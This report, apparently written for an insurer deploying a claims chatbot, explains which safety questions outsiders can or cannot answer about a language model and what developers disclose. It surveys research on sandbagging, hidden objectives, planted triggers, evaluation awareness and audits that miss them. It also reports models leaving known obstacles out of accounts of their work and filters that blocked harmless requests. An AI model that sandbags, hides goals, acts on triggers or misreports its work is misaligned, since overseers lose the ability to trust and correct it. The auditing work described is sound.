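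A replacement model needs its own tests, even if the developer recommends the switch. In Facchini's study, the pattern of bias differed between the old and new models in all four pairs. The older DeepSeek model gave larger sums to founders from elite universities. Its successor mostly favoured them by funding them more often. An auditor who looked only at the sums paid to funded founders would have thought that most of the bias had gone.

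When a retirement notice arrives, the insurer should run the old and new versions side by side while both are available, and repeat its acceptance tests on the new one. Many projects in Singapore's testing pilot took two to four weeks, so 60 days' notice should leave time for one round of tests and some repairs. The insurer should also keep the old version's answers and the prompts that produced them, because it won't be able to rerun the retired model if a customer later disputes what the chatbot said about a burst pipe.

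## Which safety questions cannot be answered without access to the model or its training?

The insurer can notice that a model has changed by comparing its answers over time. But two models could answer every test question identically and still differ in a way that matters. The table lists six safety questions that the insurer can't settle from answers alone.

| Question | What outputs can show | Access that would help |
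|---|---|---|
| Do safeguards hide a dangerous capability? | That the capability exists, if a prompt gets past the safeguards | Versions without safeguards, and fine-tuning |
| Does the model have an objective it doesn't reveal? | Odd patterns in its answers | Training data, and perhaps internal activations |
| Has someone planted a trigger? | The trigger's effect, if a test happens to include it | Training data, and perhaps internal activations |
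| Were the test questions in the training data? | A lower score on new questions | Training data |
| Has the model memorised personal data? | That it repeats a known person's details | Training data |
| Does it behave differently when it recognises a test? | Remarks about being tested | Raw reasoning and internal activations |

### Capabilities behind safeguards

Suppose a tester asks the insurer's chatbot how to break into a computer network, and it declines. The model may be unable to answer, it may be able to answer but trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The tester sees the same refusal in all three cases. Charnock and colleagues argue that, for this reason, testing only the commercial product cannot reliably measure the most a model can do.

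To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to switch off the filters and query a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The tester could also fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Such tests matter to the insurer because a customer who gets around the safeguards will have access to any harmful capabilities they were blocking.

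A model could also conceal a capability by doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse in tests than they could. The other team spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

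Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The contest had one team of testers and five specially prepared models, so it can't give a general detection rate. It does show that testers with model-level access can still get the answer wrong.

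### The search for a hidden objective

In the best-known experiment on access, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model in 2025 to have a hidden objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models have biases, and this language model learned to exploit them and not to reveal that it did so.

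Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that their techniques included behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a model's internal activations represent. The team that failed was the only one without samples of the training data, which suggests that success depended heavily on seeing them, although a single team could have failed for other reasons, such as bad luck.

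In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model that anyone can download, along with its training data. The model added film recommendations and pointless decimal places to its answers because its training documents described reward models that scored them highly. An automated red team tried 100 times to make the finished model reveal its objective and almost never succeeded, even when the red team knew what the objective was. The researchers also found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. They did not ask anyone to search for the objective, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped find it.

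An insurer would probably notice if its chatbot recommended films to people with burst pipes, and could instruct it to stop. Knowing the hidden objective helps predict what else the model will do. The replicated model also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of the later stages of its training, and a customer's complaint about films would not have revealed them.

AI agents can repeat such a search many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found the original model's objective in 13 per cent of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Success depended heavily on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. The researchers had developed the agent on the same auditing game, so it might do worse on other models.

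### Which tools help most

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct.

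The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best set-up succeeded in 58.0 per cent, also without access to the model's internals. In it, a second language model wrote many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. An insurer whose interface accepts only chat messages could not copy this exactly, but it could use a second model to write more varied questions.

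Tools that read or altered the internal activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly four points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. The agent sometimes followed false leads from these tools or failed to see what a useful clue meant. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

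*AuditBench* weakens the case for internal access somewhat, but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding about data, because none of the 13 set-ups let the agent search the training data. Both experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such results can vary with how the researchers trained the model, and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

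Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text can be useful evidence. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in medical models and asked an agent to find them. When the agent had no internal access, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning.

Providers often withhold a model's raw reasoning from customers, and sometimes from other developers. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, OpenAI relaxed some of its filters, but Anthropic still could not run evaluations that needed the models' raw reasoning. Policies vary and can change, so the insurer should check whether its provider returns the full reasoning, a summary or nothing.

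### Planted triggers

A trigger is a phrase or situation that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise wouldn't. A tampered model might recommend a dishonest repair firm only to customers who mention a particular brand of boiler. Whoever plants a trigger can leave the model's behaviour normal in almost every situation a tester would think to try.

Random testing is little help here, as with any very rare failure. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, but someone who knew the trigger could use it at any time.

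In Lamerton and Roger (2026), *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, three versions of an open-weight model encouraged extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only in certain conversations. In those conversations they did so about 70 per cent of the time. Five kinds of black-box test revealed this only when the testers knew which politician to ask about, and even then no test succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time.

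Checking the training data worked better. A language model that rated samples of the data for concerning content found planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though at that level it also flagged a larger number of harmless ones. The planted conversations encouraged violence, which probably made them easier to spot than a few dozen polite recommendations of a repair firm would be. Deployers seldom have the training data to check.

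### Contaminated scores and memorised data

A test score is contaminated if the test questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a public test has 1,000 questions, 300 of which were in the training data. If the model gets 95 per cent of those right and 70 per cent of the others, it scores 77.5 per cent, which overstates how well it does on new questions. The insurer can't detect this from the answers, because a memorised answer looks the same as one the model worked out.

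Someone with the training data could search it for the test questions. Without the data, the insurer can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls, although a fall could also mean the new questions are harder. For its own purposes, the insurer can mostly avoid the problem by testing the chatbot on private questions about its policies. These questions stay private only if the provider doesn't train on what customers send. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers often decline to promise this even to outside evaluators.

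Memorised personal data is harder to test for. If the chatbot gives a stranger's address, the insurer can't tell whether the model memorised it or made it up, unless the insurer already knows the real address. If the model refuses, it may still reveal the address to someone who asks differently. A tester with the training data could look up which people appear in it, ask the model about them, and compare the answers with those about people who don't appear in it.

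Examining the training data can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training sets in which researchers found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that others had overlooked. An insurer that has fine-tuned a model on old claims letters has that part of the training data, so it can ask the model about customers named in the letters and check the replies against the originals.

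### When a model recognises a test

Every test so far relies on the model behaving as it would with a customer, which it may not do if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six open-weight models can tell the difference. They derived a direction in the models' internal activations from prompts that announced either a real user or an evaluator, then used it to compare activations on real conversations with those on test questions.

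In every model, at least one layer separated test questions from real conversations with an area under the curve above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Yet an LLM judge found no sign that the model had recognised a test in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would contain such a sign. The signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style between the test questions and the real conversations.

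A model can recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting findings on how often this recognition matters. In one study, strengthening or weakening the internal signal associated with recognising a test changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied across models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Checking a particular model directly involves altering the signal and seeing whether the behaviour changes, which requires model-level access.

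Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Deployers can help here because they have the materials that make a test realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A score for how hard it was to tell the audits from real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate of cheating in the audits did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic tests had not been misleading. The insurer can also avoid much of the problem by grading a random sample of real conversations, since those are not tests.

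### The case for deeper access, and the objections

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on a model's inputs and outputs is not rigorous. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model has no failures, and the choice of queries also affects the result.

With internal access, a tester can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. The tester may also be able to show that a failure is unlikely. Suppose the concern is that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples. Showing that the model's activations contain no trace of whether a user is liberal or conservative would be much better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

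Documents and data help auditors target their tests. For example, an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group rated the answers used in training knows which biases to look for first.

Developers' main objection to such access is security. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even token probabilities can help reveal a model's size and design, and that an evaluator who works for several developers might carry knowledge between them. A leaked method for getting past safeguards could help criminals. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site under a confidentiality agreement. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already visit nuclear plants on a similar basis.

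These protections take staff time, so one objection is cost. Developers need people to set up and supervise access, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The people who read the results are also expensive. In a 2026 trial of its own pre-release audit, Anthropic included three saboteur models. Its automated agent identified only one, and a person reading the most suspicious transcripts caught the other two.

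A third objection is that good black-box testing may be enough. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted a flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, although it could only submit patients' details and read the predictions. It also tried to write a formula that reproduced the predictions of two models without planted flaws. The formula explained 94.7 per cent of the variation when GPT-6 Astra had no access to the weights and 95.1 per cent when it did.

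This is good news for an insurer that buys a model for pricing or fraud detection. But those models had 25 inputs each, while a chatbot accepts any text, so a tester can explore far less of what a chatbot might do. Astra also reported many trivial problems, and 15 per cent of the reported problems that could be checked did not exist.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box testing works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Based on evidence since 2024, Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access looks strongest for training data and for versions of the model without safeguards. The benefit of reading internal activations is less certain, at least with the tools researchers have tried so far.

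### What outside evaluators receive

Most independent evaluators have little more access to a model than an insurer does, so an insurer cannot assume they have already answered these questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of January 2026, most could only query a model through an interface. They rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. Some pilots gave access to a model's reasoning, but usually for a limited time or as a few fixed examples.

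A few organisations get more access. The British and American government institutes have tested some Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, and the non-profit groups METR and Apollo Research have had similar arrangements. Their access has included helpful-only versions of models, some internal documents and, in one case, an interview with a staff member. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed-weight model with full internal access.

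Outside evaluators also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also lose time to strict request limits and to models that change halfway through, which can make earlier results useless. If a developer mentions outside testing, the insurer should find out what access the testers had and for how long, because a clean result from five days of queries is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or triggers.

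### Running an open-weight model

The insurer could avoid some of these limits by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. It could then read token probabilities and internal activations, fine-tune the model to look for hidden capabilities, and test it without a host's filters. The weights would also stay the same until the insurer changed them. The insurer would need specialists to use this access well, and a firm without any may learn more by spending the money on better questions.

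Developers usually release the weights without the training data or a record of how they used it, so the insurer still could not search for contaminated test questions, look up whose personal details the model saw, or run the data check that worked for Lamerton and Roger. Some developers release more, including versions of the model from several stages of training. Heidari and colleagues used such versions of the open Olmo models to study when an internal difference between tests and real conversations appeared, which the final weights alone would not have shown. The difference was already present after the first stage and became clearer after fine-tuning.

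A deployer that runs its own model also takes over work that a commercial host might have done, such as filtering dangerous requests, blocking some outputs and watching for misuse across all the host's customers. If the insurer downloads a model, it has to choose, run and test its own filters, and it can watch only its own traffic. If it rents an open-weight model from a hosting company instead, it should ask which of these safeguards the host runs, because the original developer's tests may have included filters that the host has left out.

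Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result, so the insurer should also know whose version it has downloaded. A version a stranger has fine-tuned for insurance might be better at reading policies, but the original developer's safety tests don't cover it, and the stranger may be the only person who knows what data it was fine-tuned on.

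## What do developers tell deployers, and how far do those results carry over?

An insurer that rents its language model can't search the training data or switch off the safeguards, so it depends on the developer to report what it would find there. It needs to know:

- which uses the developer intends and which it forbids;
- which safety tests the developer ran, on which version, and how;
- which failures the developer already knows about;
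- which safeguards are active on the interface the insurer will use;
- what happens to the messages that customers send;
- which changes the developer plans, including the model's retirement.

Each answer affects what the insurer does next. For example, if the developer reports that a model tends to guess when it lacks the information to answer, the insurer can test for that first.

### One system card, entry by entry

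Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which runs to more than 200 pages, on 1 September 2026. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is for vetted organisations. The table sorts some of the card's entries by their use to an insurer building a claims chatbot on Fable.

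| Subject | What the card contains | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | A link to the usage policy, which has extra requirements for high-risk uses | Direct |
| Basic facts | Text output only; knowledge ends in June 2026 | Direct |
| Weapons and hacking | Detailed tests, some by outside firms | Direct |
| Harmful requests | Results in seven languages and two configurations | Needs a local test |
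| Hidden instructions in documents | Anthropic's best result so far on one outside benchmark | Needs a local test |
| Factual errors | More right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5 when answering from memory | Needs a local test |
| Honesty | More willing than recent Claude models to repeat false claims in a system prompt | Needs a local test |
| Training data | A paragraph naming broad types of source | Mostly missing |
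| Customers' messages | No section in the contents list | Missing |
| Planned changes | No section in the contents list | Missing |

The insurer can rely on the weapons and hacking tests because it has no sensible way to repeat them, and Anthropic describes some of them in enough detail to judge. For example, the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 attack known software flaws, but never got a complete working attack from Fable alone.

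The entry on honesty describes a known failure that a deployer can act on. If the insurer's system prompt still gives last year's excess, this model may be more likely to repeat the error, even if it has also been given the policy with the right figure. The insurer can test this by putting a small mistake in the prompt.

Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. Anthropic lists retirement dates on a separate web page. The insurer's contract should cover how long Anthropic keeps messages and whether it may study them, since the card describes sampling traffic from earlier models to test the cybersecurity filters. Information about the training data is harder to find. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful difference between the training section of the next card, in November, and those before it.

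### The same model in two configurations

Anthropic tested how often its models avoided helping with clearly harmful requests, first through the API with no system prompt and then on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, with a nearly final version of that product's prompt.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
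| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 had the worst score of the four models on the API but was nearly tied for the best on claude.ai. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, it would have given about 53 unacceptable answers on the API and 5 on claude.ai. Anthropic graded strictly, and most of the API gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model might refuse to name a dose but then explain how to inject more safely.

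Neither column describes the insurer's chatbot, which uses the API with its own system prompt. Both tests also left out the real-time monitoring that Anthropic applies to its live services, so the live results may be better. The comparison shows that safety instructions in a prompt can make a large difference, and that the safest model in one configuration may not be the safest in another. The insurer should therefore test its shortlisted models with its own prompt before choosing one.

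### How long a card stays accurate

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch". Safeguards often change after launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed Fable 5 in August 2026 to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless.

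Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. In early testing it blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Its outputs also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

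When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). This could matter to an insurer that sells cover against hacking, because a customer who describes a ransomware attack in detail might trigger the filter and get an answer from a model the insurer has never tested. The insurer should ask whether the switch applies to the interface it uses and whether the API response shows when it happens.

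Developers report some failures plainly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log and a section on "blocker deception". thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. An insurer whose chatbot runs on one of these models therefore has a specific reason to check for missing documents when the chatbot reports that a claim is complete.

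### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their models, giving one point for each of 100 indicators that a company satisfied. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

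The fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, made several others stricter and scored some companies for the first time. Willingness to take part may also affect the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's.

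A high score on the index means that a company discloses a lot, not that its model is safe. The index covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. An insurer could use it to decide which supplier to question most closely, but would still need the card for the supplier's current model.

Developers disclose less about finished agents than about the underlying models. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in early 2026, records 45 facts about each of 30 agents. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. A firm that buys a ready-made claims agent may therefore have a long system card for the underlying model and nothing comparable for the product.

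### What the law requires developers to supply

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives some downstream firms a right to information. A company that provides a general-purpose model must document it for firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can be part of;
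- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date, the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate the model;
- the type and origin of the training data and how the developer prepared it, where applicable.

The list does not include safety test results. A developer could argue that a short description of the model's limits is enough, and the insurer could reply that nobody can understand those limits well without the test results. The Act also protects trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models have to supply this documentation only if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

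The right to this information belongs to firms that build systems. An insurer that builds its own chatbot has it, but one that buys a finished chatbot must rely on the vendor to pass the information on. The separate duties on high-risk systems would help the buyer only if the chatbot were high-risk.

Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to meet the duty by filling in a standard form, publishing a contact address and answering downstream firms' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. An insurer could use such a request to ask which configuration a published test covered.

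California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model covering its intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours.

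These state laws address catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A developer could therefore comply without publishing anything about invented exclusion clauses.

American health regulators went further for hospitals. From January 2025, a federal rule required suppliers of certified health-record software to show hospitals 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. These included the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, its measured performance and how the supplier checked it for fairness. A supplier could mark some items, such as external validation, as unavailable, but the hospital would see that they were missing. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement to reduce the burden on software companies. Without it, hospitals would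 have to negotiate for the same information in their contracts.

### Multiple choice and open questions

Even a full and honest test report may not predict how a model behaves inside an application. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest direct check of this, with 60,112 scored answers from six models on four public tests. Gringras fixed the main hypotheses and analysis in advance. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, the balance between refusing harmful requests and accepting safe ones, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them).

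To compare formats, one part of the work had five models answer the same 220 questions, first by choosing from a list of options and then in their own words. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers for four of the subjects.

| Subject | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
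| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format changed these scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. It also changed the ranking, with GPT-5.2 best at avoiding sycophancy in multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 best in open-ended answers.

A program marked the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge marked the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the difference in marking. This matters little to a deployer, because a published score reflects both the answers and how they were marked. The insurer's customers don't send multiple-choice questions, so a developer's score on them is a poor guide to what the chatbot will write.

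### Application structures that lowered the scores

Gringras also compared asking the models directly with running them in three "scaffolds", meaning software that organises a model's calls and tools.

| Structure | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question in one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools | 75.1% |
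| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the draft, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, answers the parts separately and combines the answers | 68.6% |

The tool-using and critic structures made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Each of its calls received only part of the question, usually without the list of options. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models he retested recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the lost points. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from missing information, and it doesn't show that the models themselves had become less safe.

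The same thing could happen to a customer who writes that a pipe burst the day after their policy lapsed and asks about the kitchen floor. A chatbot that splits this into one question about pipes and another about floors may leave the lapse out of both questions. The final call still has access to the original message, but it would then be combining two answers that don't account for the most important fact.

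The effects also varied widely between models. Under map-reduce, the average score for avoiding sycophancy barely changed, but Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and that of Meta's Llama 4 rose by 18.8. An insurer therefore can't adjust a developer's score for the insurer's own software just by subtracting seven points.

The critic caused a different problem on the bias test. On questions with a clear answer in the accompanying passage, the models' accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. In a related experiment, strong instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points compared with asking directly. The same number of calls with minimal instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, so the extra calls alone don't explain the largest falls. Models more often replied that they couldn't tell. If the insurer adds a reviewer with stern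 warnings against promising cover, its chatbot may stop confirming cover that the policy plainly grants.

These scaffolds were simple versions without document search, and the models date from February 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or commercial software. In a small 50-question trial, map-reduce lowered the score by 4 points in a commercial framework and by 28 in Gringras's own version, probably because each call in the commercial version included the whole question. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped build the test software, but map-reduce still lowered the score by 5.6 points when Opus 4.6 was excluded.

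The scoring method also mattered, because counting refusals by keyword instead of using an LLM judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The insurer should ask a developer how it scored its tests, as well as what the results were.

### The voting test

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good sent voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of the answers given in October about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude told one voter in Michigan that the registration deadlines were later than they really were.

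Anthropic replied that the group had done part of its research through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The interfaces do differ. On claude.ai, a question about voting brings up a banner linking to TurboVote, a non-partisan information service (Prem and Kshirsagar, *AI Election Policy*, 2026). In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would soon answer such questions with official data (Financial Express, *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results*, 2026). Some of the October answers may predate that change.

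The group said it had compared Claude's API and web answers in a separate internal study and found them similar. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. NPR doesn't give that study's figures, so readers can't tell how closely the answers matched or whether the web answers came with a banner that would have directed voters to the correct deadline.

Meta made a similar objection in 2024, after experts rated half of the election answers from five AI models as inaccurate. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* quotes the company's reply that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that Meta's public product mostly directed people to official sources. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), two of the testers pointed out that other companies' public chatbots ran on Llama 2.

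The developers' objection is more worrying than reassuring for a deployer, because if the banner and the official data belong to the consumer product, a company that builds on the API has to supply its own equivalents. An API test may misrepresent claude.ai and still be the right test for the insurer. Conversely, staff who try out a model on the consumer website and like its answers have tested safeguards that their own chatbot may lack.

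NPR also found that chatbots did not always stick to their refusals. It asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all declined at first. Four of them listed candidates matching the user's politics within two or three prompts, after the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. A test that stopped at the first reply would have recorded five successful refusals. The insurer should include impatient follow-ups in its own tests, because customers dealing with an urgent problem such as a leaking ceiling are likely to send them.

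### Why developers hold information back

Security is a good reason to withhold some details, such as prompts that defeat a filter or the exact score at which it blocks a message. But attackers gain very little from learning how many questions a test had, which languages it covered or whether the filters were on, and an insurer needs these facts to decide whether a result applies to it. For its harmful-request tests, Anthropic publishes the languages and whether the filters were on, but not the number of questions.

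Trade secrecy is a stronger argument for withholding details about training data, which is expensive to collect and prepare, because a competitor could learn a lot from a full description. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value openness more than consumers do. A developer could also answer narrower questions without giving a full description, such as whether it removed a particular public test from the data.

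Developers also have legal worries. A detailed list of training data sources may invite copyright claims, and a record of known failures could help an injured customer prove that the company knew about them. Employers in New York had a similar reason to keep their bias audits private. Fear of liability helps explain why developers withhold known failures, but it is a weaker justification for doing so, because the failures exist whether or not the developer records them, and the deployer is often in the best position to prevent harm. If Anthropic's tests show that a model repeats errors in its system prompt, an insurer that deploys the model and knows this can check its prompt for errors in an afternoon.

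## How can a deployer get, or do without, evidence it cannot produce?

When a supplier won't share its test results, the insurer can require them in the contract, rely on an auditor who has seen them, or share the work of testing with other deployers. If none of these works, the insurer can set up the chatbot so that an undetected fault does little damage.

### Writing the evidence into the contract

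The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) shows how much evidence a public buyer can ask a supplier for. The clauses require the supplier to test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds agreed in advance, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. The supplier must give the buyer the test logs and signed, dated test reports. It must also keep the system's logs for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end.

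The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The auditors can interview staff and visit the supplier's offices. The buyer pays for the auditor and covers the supplier's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier has broken its obligations.

The clauses don't set a level of accuracy. The buyer must describe the required levels in an almost blank annex, and gains very little by writing "high". The insurer could write that the chatbot must make no more than 8 errors on 300 new questions that the insurer chooses. Passing that test would support a claim that fewer than 5 per cent of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

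The clauses are weaker on changes to the system. The supplier must update its technical documents after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A supplier that replaced the underlying model but considered the change unimportant might not tell the buyer, and the clauses set no period of advance notice.

Suppliers don't have to accept any of this, and the European Commission describes the clauses as a working document. Its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells expected most purchases to fall under the 2023 light version, which left buyers to choose the clauses and standards themselves. Private companies can borrow from both versions, and the IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*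 describes the clauses as a fast-growing influence on private contracts.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) instructs American federal agencies to request four things when they buy a language model: the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Asking for evaluation results is optional. The memorandum is about truthfulness and political neutrality, so an agency could follow it fully without learning anything about data leakage.

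The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed stricter terms. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on a draft clause until 3 August 2026, ahead of any formal rule. According to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026), contractors would give at least 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as a switch of model provider. They would have seven days to report a change that meaningfully increased bias or weakened safety features, and 72 hours to report incidents. The draft also includes traceability and a right for the government to evaluate the model, according to OrangeSlices AI's *GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors*.

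Industry strongly resisted an earlier draft from March 2026. The June version states that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It also exempts language models inside common commercial products such as word processors. If the US government has conceded these points, an insurer with one chatbot shouldn't expect to see a developer's internal files.

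The insurer has more bargaining power with a claims-software firm that wants its business than with a large model developer that offers everyone the same terms. The last column below is a rough estimate of what a small insurer could get from the software firm.

| Evidence | EU clauses for high-risk systems | US federal terms | Realistic for a small insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Full test reports and logs | A card on request; evaluation results optional | A summary of the tests, and permission to run its own |
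| Changes | Updated documents after a substantial modification | 30 days' notice of material changes (draft) | Notice by email, and a right to leave |
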